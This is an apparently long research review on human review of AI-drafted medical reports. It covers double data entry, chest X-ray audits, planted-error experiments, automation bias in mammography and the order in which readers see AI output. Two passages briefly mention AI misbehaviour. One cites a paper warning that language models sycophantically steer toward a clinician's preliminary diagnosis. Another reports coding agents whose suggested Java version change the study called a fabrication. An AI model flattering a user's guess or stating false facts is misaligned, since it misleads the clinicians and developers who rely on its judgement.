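People compared two versions of the same record long before AI drafts existed. In double entry, they type data from paper forms into a computer twice and investigate every mismatch, which resembles comparing two reports. In visual checking, they type the data once and look it over, which resembles editing a single report. Randomised experiments have tested the two methods against each other.

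Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to double entry, visual checking or single entry. Each student entered 30 data sheets. Visual checking led to about thirty times as many errors as double entry (2,958% more), which suggests that double entry left very few. Visual checking was not significantly better than single entry. Errors gave 66% of the visual checkers a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of a questionnaire's reliability.

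For *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019), Barchard, Freeman and colleagues made deliberate mistakes while entering 20 data sheets. They then asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct the mistakes by double entry, visual checking, reading the data aloud alone or reading it aloud with a partner. Double entry was again the most accurate method, though it was slower than reading aloud alone.

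The errors that remained after double entry all occurred when participants made the two entries match each other but not the original sheet, sometimes by introducing a new error. Barchard and colleagues suggest directing attention to the original sheet, perhaps by having a new person settle the mismatches. A comparison interface could lead to the same mistake if it let the reviewer resolve each difference by clicking on one of the two versions without returning to the X-ray.

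The advantage looks smaller in professional use. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a 2023 meta-analysis, reports a pooled error rate of 0.29% for single entry and 0.14% for double entry. These rates come from different studies, so differences in staff, forms and software may explain part of the gap. Some of the clinical teams used a third person to settle discrepancies between two independent entries.

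Comparison also works unusually well for typing. Two people who make random errors will rarely type the same wrong digit in the same box, so b is close to zero. Checking the paper form usually shows which entry is right, so q is close to one. X-ray reading may have neither advantage, since two readers can miss a faint nodule for the same reason, and a third may not be sure it is there.

### Errors in approved reports

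Two audits give some idea of h and a in radiology. In both, radiologists looked for errors in human and AI reports on the same chest X-rays without knowing which were which. The human reports came from routine care, so they show how often validated reports are wrong.

Tanno and colleagues published the older audit as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024. We can learn little about the accuracy of current AI from their system, Flamingo-CXR, but the audit's design is still informative. Two radiologists checked each report on 554 cases, some from an American hospital and some from a hospital group in India. The table gives the average number of errors per report, with clinically significant errors in brackets.

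| X-rays | AI draft | Human report |
|---|---|---|
| India, normal | 0.04 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.08) |
| India, abnormal | 0.12 (0.09) | 0.15 (0.11) |
| United States, abnormal | 0.41 (0.29) | 0.13 (0.10) |

The averages of 0.29 and 0.10 that the 2026 review quotes therefore cover only abnormal American X-rays. On the Indian X-rays, the AI reports had fewer errors than the human ones. The American reports were more detailed and less standardised, which may have made them harder for the system to imitate.

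Some of the statements counted as errors in the human reports may have been correct. The radiologists who wrote the original reports could consult earlier scans and other views, but the auditors saw only a single frontal image. An auditor might reject "in comparison to the previous radiograph" because the previous radiograph was unavailable, and the study counted such cases as wrong findings.

*Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested MAIRA-X, a system that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic trained on Mayo's own X-rays. Nine radiologists reviewed the original and AI reports for 600 examinations from 2023, with three checking each report. They were also given the patients' earlier images where these existed. The researchers chose half of the examinations because the patients had catheters and tubes, which are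 hard to report.

| Reports with at least one | Original | MAIRA-X |
|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Error of any kind | 15.4% | 20.6% |
| Missing sentence | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Wrong sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |

A critical error is one that could endanger the patient or lead to mistakes in treatment. The reviewers found something to correct in about one in six or seven of the approved human reports, so a validated report cannot be assumed to be correct when checking another report against it.

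Most of the difference between the two kinds of report comes from missing sentences. The AI reports were barely more likely than the originals to contain a wrong sentence. Omissions are hard to notice in a single draft, which is some reason to expect an independent human report to help.

### How far the mistakes overlap

Finding b requires a count of the cases where both reports were wrong, which average error rates don't provide. Among cases where at least one report had a clinically significant error, Tanno and colleagues found that both reports had one in 27% of the American cases and 21% of the Indian ones.

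In the model, the comparable overlap is b/(h + a − b). If each report is wrong 10% of the time, the overlap is 5% when mistakes are independent and 43% when b is 0.06. The observed overlaps correspond to a b of about 0.035 to 0.043. In that range, under the same assumptions, comparison beats editing alone only if arbitration is right 89% to 94% of the time.

This probably overstates the problem, because the count was by case rather than by finding. If the human report has the wrong heart size and the AI draft omits some fluid, the case counts as an overlap even though comparing the reports would expose both mistakes. The count is also biased the other way, because the auditors may miss a finding that is subtle enough to be missing from both reports.

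Among the audit's cases where only one report had a significant error, always siding with the human report would have been right 83% of the time in the American cases and 60% in the Indian ones. In one case, the radiologist reported an enlarged heart, but the AI correctly described the heart's size as at the upper limit of normal. The AI's mistakes included missing small amounts of fluid and confusing single-lead and dual-lead pacemakers.

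These differences led Tanno and colleagues to test whether radiologists and the AI could do better together. They inserted the auditors' corrections into the AI reports, then asked other radiologists to compare the edited versions with the originals. The auditors had corrected the AI reports without seeing the human ones, so this tested only editing.

At least one of two radiologists judged the edited AI report equal to the original or better in 80% of the Indian cases and 66% of the American ones, up from 63% and 54% for the same reports before editing. The corrections helped, but the measure is lenient because one radiologist's approval was enough. Both radiologists still preferred the original in the remaining 20% and 34% of cases, respectively, even though an expert had just corrected the AI version. Some corrections were clumsy, such as replacing a whole sentence with the word "Cardiomegaly".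 Nobody counted the errors left in the edited reports, so the experiment gives no value for d.

The preference test resembled a comparison interface. The radiologists saw the X-ray and both reports, in random order and without the authors' names, but they only had to say which report was more useful and why. If they had also written a final report, the study could have measured the errors that remained after comparison.

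### Whether reviewers can settle a disagreement

The MAIRA-X reviewers often disagreed even though they had the images. Sharma and colleagues measured how similarly the reviewers scored the reports using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and found a value of 0.44.

The reviewers agreed even less on individual corrections. At least one reviewer corrected or added a sentence in 369 places in the AI reports, and in 295 of these (80%) only one of the three did so. In the original reports, only one reviewer did so in 258 of 302 places (85%). Real agreement was even lower, because the researchers counted two reviewers as agreeing if they changed the same sentence or both added something to the same report, even when their corrections differed.

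When only one of three radiologists makes a correction, either the other two have missed an error or she has made a false correction. In the model, either d is lower than one might hope or f is higher. If all the corrections to the AI reports were right, the average reviewer caught only 40% to 47% of the errors that the three found between them. Some of the disagreement may have been about how much detail a report needs, although reviewers were instructed not to make stylistic changes.

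One AI report placed the tip of a new catheter in the superior vena cava, the large vein that leads into the heart. One reviewer changed the location to a smaller vein nearby, another wrote that the catheter had looped up into a vein in the neck, and the third accepted the report unchanged. Both reviewers who changed the report called the error critical. A second report might well have drawn attention to the catheter, but the reviewer would still have had to work out where it was.

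The three most senior radiologists later re-examined every case that anyone had marked as critical and decided by majority. The share of original human reports with a critical error fell from 3.0% to 1.2%, and the share of AI reports from 4.6% to 3.1%. So they rejected more than half of the critical errors in the human reports but only about a third of those in the AI reports. As a result, the AI rate went from about 1.5 times the human rate to about 2.6 times. These numbers are small, though, since the final rates amount to about 7 human reports and 19 AI reports out of 600 of each kind.

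At these later rates, a reviewer who always sided with the human report would be right in about 72% of disagreements over critical errors, assuming that the two kinds of report rarely have a critical error in the same case. The figure is rough because it treats a whole report as a single finding. But a reviewer who chose correctly less often than that would produce worse reports than if she had signed the human one without reading it.

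### Adding more checkers

If two authors can miss the same thing, a hospital might try adding more authors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested something similar. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others, then ran eleven AI systems on them. Most were general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and two were commercial reviewing tools.

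The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Running the same general model three times did not uncover additional errors, so the improvement came from using different systems. Likewise, a second AI draft from the same system would probably repeat most of the mistakes in the first, and b would be almost as large as a.

Different systems still miss some of the same errors. If the eleven had missed errors independently, each at its own rate, about one error in 6,500 would have escaped all of them. In fact, seven of the 100 errors did, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system's report included a question about unreported ones.

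The systems had only the altered paper. Simple word matching against the original would have revealed the deletions. A language model might have done worse. Litvak cites *AbsenceBench* (2025), in which models were bad at identifying what was missing even though they had both the complete document and the shortened one.

Pooling also produces a lot to read. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments in total, about 39 for each planted error they caught together. Many of these comments must repeat each other, and others may concern real faults in the original papers. Litvak did not check how many were false. He used a language model to decide which comments matched a planted error, and checked only some of its decisions himself. It is also unclear how closely his planted errors resemble the ones psychologists make.

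Human and AI reviewers may also look for different kinds of problem. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied the review of instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to behave in a software project. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of the concerns raised by humans and 5.4% of those raised by AI reviewers, while formatting and structure accounted for 2.8% of human concerns and 19.0% of AI concerns. In 109 of 139 proposed changes that contained an AI-written instruction file and had both human and AI reviewers, a human caught at least one substantive problem that the AI review had missed.

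They then asked three AI coding agents, given the full project files, to review 446 of the proposed changes, about which humans had raised 1,912 valid concerns. Individually, the agents raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of these concerns, and together they raised 6.9%. Only three concerns came up in all three agents' reviews. These figures are low partly because the scoring was strict and the weakest agent wrote very short reviews. It would help to know how many of these concerns a second human would have raised, since the MAIRA-X reviewers rarely made the same correction. The test also counted only concerns that humans had raised, so it can't show how many of the agents' other comments were useful.

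Two reviewers who catch mostly different problems are therefore not necessarily a good pair. In the model, both reports answer the same question. If one reviewer comments on missing rules and the other on typing errors, nearly every comment appears in only one report, and a person has to judge it without a second opinion.

Two AI systems can also agree on the same mistake. One instruction file described Java 21 as the programming language's current long-term support version, and a human reviewer confirmed this. Two of the agents, built on models from different companies, each told the author to change it to Java 25. Yang and colleagues call this a fabrication. But Java 25 became a long-term support version in September 2025, so the agents may have judged an older file by newer facts. Either way, a reviewer who took their agreement as confirmation would have replaced a correct statement with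 an incorrect one.

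## What reviewers miss when they edit an AI draft

The more errors reviewers already catch when they edit a single AI draft, the less a comparison interface can help. Researchers have tried to measure this by planting errors in drafts and checking which remain after review. The experiments are small and their results look contradictory. Physicians who edited AI replies to patients left about two-thirds of the planted errors uncorrected, while readers who edited AI drafts of CT reports made slightly fewer errors than when they started from a standard template.

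### Faulty replies to patients

In patient messaging, a patient writes to the clinic through an online portal, an AI system drafts a reply, and a physician edits it and sends it. Biro and colleagues simulated this in a study that appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* both summarise it. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies. Four of the replies contained a serious error:

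- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and physicians missed two-thirds of them on average. Only one physician fixed all four. Five noticed the problem with the reply about the child.

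The typo and the vaccine advice are errors of commission, while the other two replies mainly leave out a warning. Four errors are too few to show whether missing warnings are harder to catch. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tests AI checkers on clinical notes, physicians caught a quarter to a third of both kinds of error.

Depending on the message, 35% to 45% of the physicians, at most nine people, sent the faulty reply unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians edited each faulty reply and still left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have misjudged these physicians.

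In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% believed they were safe to use. Of the 20 physicians, 19 had sent at least one faulty reply, so at least 14 considered the drafts safe despite having sent one. They presumably did not realize they had missed anything.

All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the experiment gives a miss rate but can't show over-reliance. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the number of faulty drafts to test it.

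Without a group that worked unaided, it is also hard to predict what effect a comparison interface would have had. A reply that sends the child to an emergency department would be hard to overlook next to one about stomach viruses. But a physician would have to write that reply first, and we don't know how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis before seeing the AI's version.

### A pilot with chest CT reports

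Acosta, Dogra and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024). One radiologist and two residents each reported on 20 chest CT scans. For half of the scans they edited an AI draft, and for the other half they followed standard practice and edited a template in which every finding was normal.

GPT-4 simulated the AI drafts by inserting the findings from each scan's original report into the normal template, then adding one to three errors to half of the drafts. These errors imitated common mistakes of real systems, such as false or missed findings. The readers had the scan open and could change anything in the draft. Another experienced radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors.

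| | AI draft | Normal template |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | 30 | 29 |
| Significant errors per report | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Median reporting time | 435 seconds | 573 seconds |

A recording error left 59 reports instead of 60. The time saved was statistically significant but varied a lot between readers. One reader's average time fell from 717 to 398 seconds, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015. The difference in errors was not significant.

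Acosta and colleagues take this as a sign that drafts can save time without making reports less accurate. The time saving may be real, but the study is far too small to support the claim about accuracy. The averages correspond to about 8 errors with AI drafts and 11 with the template. Using the published standard deviations (0.52 and 0.78), and treating the reports as independent even though the same three people wrote them all, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is

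(0.27 − 0.38) ± 1.96 × √(0.52²/30 + 0.78²/29) = −0.11 ± 0.34

The data are compatible with AI drafts leading to anything from 0.45 fewer errors per report to 0.23 more, and the latter would be a 60% increase in the error rate. The non-significant result therefore doesn't establish whether AI drafts raise or lower the error rate. To show safety, researchers would have to decide in advance how large an increase they could tolerate and then collect enough reports to rule it out. With the same spread of errors, ruling out an extra 0.1 errors per report would take about 340 reports in each group, even if both groups turned out to have the same average number of errors.

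The template is also not a fully neutral comparison, because it is in effect a draft that omits every abnormality in the scan. It contains sentences such as "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax." If the patient has fluid around the lung and the reader misses it, that false sentence stays in the signed report. The template therefore also anchors readers, towards normal findings.

The simulated AI drafts started with the findings of a radiologist who had already read the scan. Even with the planted errors, this gave them a considerable advantage that a real AI system would not have. The pilot can't show how editing either kind of draft compares with writing a report from scratch.

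### Why highlighting may hide an omission

The software in the pilot highlighted every abnormal finding in the AI draft, whether or not it was true. On the invented X-ray, it would have highlighted the false rib fracture.

The missing nodule would not have been highlighted. When the draft omits a finding, the template's normal sentence stays in place and looks the same as the correct normal sentences around it. This kind of highlighting can help with commission errors, but it doesn't reveal omissions and might even draw attention away from them. Acosta and colleagues don't give separate results for false and missed findings, so we can't tell whether their readers had this problem.

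The paper also doesn't report how many planted errors survived. About half of the 30 AI-assisted reports began with one to three planted errors each, or roughly 15 to 45 in total. About 8 significant errors, planted or not, remained at the end. The readers probably removed a good share of the planted ones, unless the checking radiologist judged many of them too minor to count.

Four of the seven authors, including Acosta, work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, a company that one of them co-founded. This is no reason to dismiss the numbers, but a replication by people without a stake in the product would be useful. Acosta and colleagues call for a large trial with real AI drafts.

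### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

There is more evidence on how doctors respond to a short AI suggestion than on how they edit a full draft. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories, which help to decide what happens to the patient next, to 50 mammograms. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each mammogram and presented it as an AI's. The suggestions were right on all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong on 12 of the next 40. The next table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly, with group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

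| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even those averaging more than 15 years of experience were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The radiologists did not read any images without AI in the experiment, so some of the drop in accuracy may be due to harder images. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which may also have led them to trust the AI more readily than they would a real system.

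These percentages are for categories, not whole reports. A radiologist checking a category has only one answer to consider, but in a draft she first has to find the wrong statement among many that are mostly correct. That could make errors in a draft easier to miss. Some may be easier to catch, though, because a statement like "fracture of the left sixth rib" gives her a specific place to look, while a wrong category may come down to a judgement about how suspicious something seems.

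*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as a signal rather than proof. It also describes a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. That result is compatible with the findings of Dratsch and colleagues, who measured what happens when the AI is wrong, because an AI that is usually right can still improve results overall.

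### False alarms and missed cancers

*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports a newer experiment that used a real system's mistakes and included a reading without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The final set of 60 mammograms included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 false alarms.

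AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports results published in *Radiology* in July 2026. For cancers the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% with AI. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, since the same readers did better without AI. Their eyes also paused on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47.

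On the false alarms, readers recalled fewer healthy women with AI than alone, and median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The prompts may have helped, even though they were wrong, because each came with a suspicion score. A low score may have reassured readers about something that had worried them before. In one normal mammogram, the AI marked three areas with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who marked a false finding fell from six to two.

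Readers always did the reading with AI second, so memory or practice could have influenced the results. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience with such tools and that the study covered only one vendor's software.

Less experienced readers may be more easily misled by false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

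Together, these two studies suggest that an experienced reviewer would be more likely to delete the invented fracture than to add the missing nodule. If that also holds for full drafts, a comparison interface could help most with omissions. The physicians in the messaging experiment missed both kinds of error about equally often, but they had no image to check the false statements against.

Reviewers do not always defer to a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader followed either an AI or a human first reader. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised too many false alarms at the chosen threshold.

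### What planting errors can and cannot measure

Researchers can have a language model plant the errors, as Rao and colleagues did, and *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) gives detailed rules for this. Each sentence can have only one error, and the error has to be medically plausible. Swapping "normal" for "unremarkable" doesn't count, because the meaning stays the same. To create an omission, the model removes a finding that would affect diagnosis or treatment and makes sure the remaining text still reads naturally. These rules were meant for testing AI evaluators, but an experiment with human reviewers would need similar ones.

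Planting errors that matter is surprisingly hard. *RadMatch* (2026), a benchmark for software that evaluates radiology reports, used planted errors that were all intended to be clinically significant. Four radiologists who didn't know which errors were planted then marked up the reports and graded 71% of the false findings as insignificant. A reviewer who leaves such a finding in a draft may have noticed it and decided it wasn't worth correcting, but an experiment with planted errors would record a miss.

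The radiologists also didn't log every planted error. They recorded an average of 2.7 errors per reading in reports with three or four planted errors, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. They may have merged some errors into one entry. Still, finding errors was their only task, and a busy reviewer who also has to produce a report is unlikely to do better.

Omissions pose a further problem because a report often mentions an important finding twice. If researchers delete a nodule from the findings but leave it in the conclusion, a careful reader can catch the gap without looking at the X-ray. Deleting it from both places is a different test, because only the X-ray can then reveal the omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* points out that there is no published figure for how often people catch omissions when the finding still appears elsewhere in the report.

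People also miss many planted errors in text that no AI wrote. In the study by Shen and colleagues, two residents who proofread emergency radiology reports caught 25% and 50% of the critical omissions, and each caught 33% of the other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* gives a wider range for the same study, from 42% to 92% across twelve readers, for dropped words that a reader can detect from the text. Part of the two-thirds miss rate in patient messaging could therefore come from ordinary bad proofreading rather than automation bias. A fair test would give some reviewers the same draft and tell them that a colleague wrote it.

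### Why the results clash

The messaging experiment and the CT pilot contradict each other partly because the researchers counted errors differently. Biro and colleagues counted the planted errors that physicians missed, while Acosta and colleagues counted significant errors per finished report. The physicians missed an average of 2.7 errors in 18 messages, or 0.15 per message, compared with the 0.27 errors per report that the CT readers left. This doesn't mean that the physicians were more careful, because a message is much shorter than a CT report, but it does show that the headline figures are hardly comparable.

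The share of faulty material also differed.

| Experiment | What the reviewers received | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Full replies to patients | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Suggested categories | 12 of 40 (30%), after 10 correct ones |
| Taib and colleagues | Marks on mammograms | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| Acosta and colleagues | Full CT reports | Half |

If people relax when errors are rare, the CT readers had more reason to stay alert than the physicians did. Reviewers in practice may have less reason than either group, since fewer than 5% of the AI reports in the MAIRA-X audit had a critical error. But none of these experiments varied only the frequency of errors, and Taib and colleagues found heavy over-reliance even though the AI was wrong on nearly half of the cases.

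The difference between the tasks may explain more. The CT readers had to go through the scan anyway and could correct the draft along the way. The physicians, however, could send a reply that sounded complete without forming their own diagnosis. They had to think of ketoacidosis before they could notice that the advice about stomach viruses was dangerous.

Access to the source helps only if the reviewer uses it. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and still followed wrong suggestions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside the text found 50.4% of the omissions, and it calls that figure optimistic.

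Training doesn't seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that compared physicians who received some wrong AI advice with others who received error-free advice. All had received AI training, but according to Sánchez, the wrong advice still misled those who received it. The physicians were given diagnostic advice, not a draft, so they had no text to edit.

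Time pressure probably makes all of this worse, but there is little direct evidence. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial's opinion that time pressure will compound automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues did find that pathologists relied more on the AI's number when they had to hurry, though only when estimating a percentage.

### Larger studies with real drafts

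Larger studies use real AI drafts, but they tend to measure quality or speed instead of the errors that reviewers miss. For example, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) found faster reporting and no change in rated accuracy during live use at Northwestern Medicine.

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a later version of *From Bench to Bedside*, came close to testing a comparison interface. For each patient, one junior radiologist wrote a report with AI assistance and another wrote one independently, so the hospital had both reports on the same X-ray before a senior radiologist finalised them. The published outcomes are quality scores, preferences, agreement and reading time. The same set-up could have measured whether the human report helped seniors catch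 more errors if it had included planted errors and a second group of seniors who saw only the AI-assisted report.

Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies of AI-written medical reports up to May 2026. They judged none to be at low risk of bias and 86 to be at high or serious risk. They couldn't combine results for any outcome because no two studies had measured it in a compatible way.

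### The baseline in the error model

The case for comparison depends heavily on the catch rate, which is uncertain. The next table uses the earlier model of a single yes-or-no finding. As before, each report is wrong 10% of the time and an editor makes 1% of correct statements wrong. The overlap between human and AI mistakes is what Tanno and colleagues observed in chest X-ray reports.

| Errors caught when editing alone | Errors left per 1,000 findings | Arbitration must be right more than |
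|---|---|---|
| One-third | 76 | 69–71% of the time |
| 60% | 49 | 89–94% |
| 80% | 29 | Impossible |

If radiologists catch as few errors as the physicians in the messaging experiment, a comparison interface could reduce errors even with mediocre arbitration. But if they catch 80% of errors, even perfect arbitration could not reduce errors unless reviewers also checked the passages where the reports agree. The CT pilot doesn't report a catch rate, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

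## The effect of reading order and source labels

In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers missed more cancers when they saw an AI's marks than when they read alone. One remedy is to have reviewers, such as a radiologist reading an X-ray, record a provisional judgement before they see the AI draft. Another is to change the label that names the source of each text. Both are much cheaper than a second human report, and researchers have tested both, though mostly on single findings and diagnoses instead of full reports.

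### The case for answering first

On the invented X-ray, a radiologist who has to record her own findings before seeing the AI draft must search the whole image instead of checking the draft's sentences. If she writes down the nodule, its absence from the draft becomes a visible disagreement. Her findings are also independent of the AI's, so the two are less likely to share a mistake. If she later drops the nodule, an auditor can see from her recorded findings that she had found it, which the signed report alone would not show.

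The AI also has to work independently, so its prompt should not include a provisional judgement. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician's preliminary diagnosis may steer a language model towards a wrong answer that seems to confirm it. The paper suggests, only as a hypothesis, recording the clinician's and the model's judgements before either side shares a diagnosis.

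The main objection to having radiologists write their own report before seeing the AI's is that people tend to defend an answer they have committed to. A radiologist who wrote "fluid on the right" may decide that the AI's "left" is wrong. If she settles every disagreement in her own favour, the comparison doesn't change her report.

### Veterinary radiologists and dog X-rays

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both the idea and the objection with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Their AI is old and produced a list of findings with confidence scores, not a written report, but the experiment is still useful because it changed only the reading order.

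Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. The AI flagged a finding if its confidence was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight answered first, then clicked a button to see the AI's output and could revise their answers. The correct answer was the one given by at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists for the same image.

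| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

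The overall gap in agreement looks tiny because most findings were absent and both the radiologists and the AI marked them as absent. On findings that the AI flagged, the radiologists who saw its output from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first.

Comparing findings just below and just above the 60% threshold gives a better estimate of the flags' effect. A finding at 61% confidence is hardly different from one at 59%, but only the first gets a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI output at once reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. For those who answered first, the rate rose from 25% to 40%. They had made nearly all of these diagnoses before seeing a flag, so this 15-point jump must mostly reflect real differences between the findings. The other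 13 of the 28 points are a rough estimate of what the early flag added.

This extra influence was mostly confined to findings that were not critical for the animal. Radiologists accepted 76% of the flags on non-critical findings when they saw the flags immediately and 65% when they gave their own answers first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their results. Requiring provisional answers only for critical findings would save time, but those may be the findings where the requirement has the least effect.

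### Less agreement, but no fewer errors

Overall, the radiologists who answered first were no more accurate. They did better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and worse when it was right (94% against 96%). On these figures, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on 6% of all findings. These differences are all uncertain, since the standard errors range from one to four points.

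There is also good evidence that readers who answer before seeing the AI's output tend to keep their answers. The eight radiologists who answered first made 10,560 judgements and changed 70 of them after seeing the output, which is about 5% of the judgements on which they had disagreed with the AI. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they dropped one that it had not flagged.

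The radiologists probably should have changed more of their answers. By the panel's standard, the AI was wrong on 6% of findings and this group on 10%, so a radiologist who always deferred to the AI would have scored higher than the group did. After the revisions, the group and the AI still disagreed on 11% of findings. Each finding is a yes-or-no question, so exactly one side is wrong in each disagreement. Given the 4-point gap in error rates, the 11% must split into about 7.5% where the radiologists were wrong and 3.5% where the AI was. The AI was therefore right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, though "right" means only that it matched the panel's majority, and the researchers deliberately chose images on which the panel had been divided.

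Making a disagreement visible also didn't lead people to investigate it. When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who had answered before seeing it. These rates are imprecise, and some participants never asked for a second opinion, but the lower rate among those who answered first is a bad sign for a comparison interface, which depends on reviewers taking disagreements seriously.

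Fogliato and colleagues were surprised to find no time penalty for answering first, but this result may not apply to reports. Their participants had to tick the same 33 boxes in either order, whereas a radiologist who normally edits a draft would have to write something extra. Time per image also varied so much, from about one minute to over six, that the study could easily have missed a real difference. Participants who answered first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, compared with 4.2 in the other group, which is understandable because they had already finished the work when it appeared.

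Earlier experiments, mostly with lay participants, had similarly mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, one found a marginal gain in accuracy from provisional predictions, another found no difference, and a third found less reliance on wrong advice. Researchers have tried other steps that force people to think before they accept advice, such as showing it only on request or after a delay. These steps improved decisions and reduced reliance on AI, but people took longer to decide.

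A gentler version might work better. Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing the AI's output at once but asking radiologists to give a written reason, or get a second opinion, when they overrule it on a critical finding. This would counter under-reliance on the AI but do little about wrong suggestions that radiologists accept. To catch those, the interface would also need to ask for reasons when radiologists agree, and they would probably soon tire of that.

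### Estimating alone, then with AI

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the experts also first estimated the share of tumour cells on their own, but they didn't see the AI's estimates until at least two weeks later. By then they had probably forgotten most of their first answers, so they had less reason to stick to them than the veterinary radiologists did.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert's estimate moved across the 25% threshold to the same side as the AI's. The change made 29 wrong estimates correct and 38 correct estimates wrong.

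The published automation-bias rate of 7% is 38 divided by all 560 assisted assessments. It is easy to misread as the chance that an expert gives in to a wrong suggestion. That chance would be higher, because it would be calculated from only the cases where the expert had been right alone and the AI was wrong, and there must be fewer of those. The 7% also leaves out any shift that doesn't cross the cutoff, such as when the AI leads an expert to move from a correct 60% to a wrong 40%.

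If switches were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 38 would still occur about a third of the time, so these counts don't show that the AI did more harm than good. The AI clearly helped by another measure, the average distance from the true value, which fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

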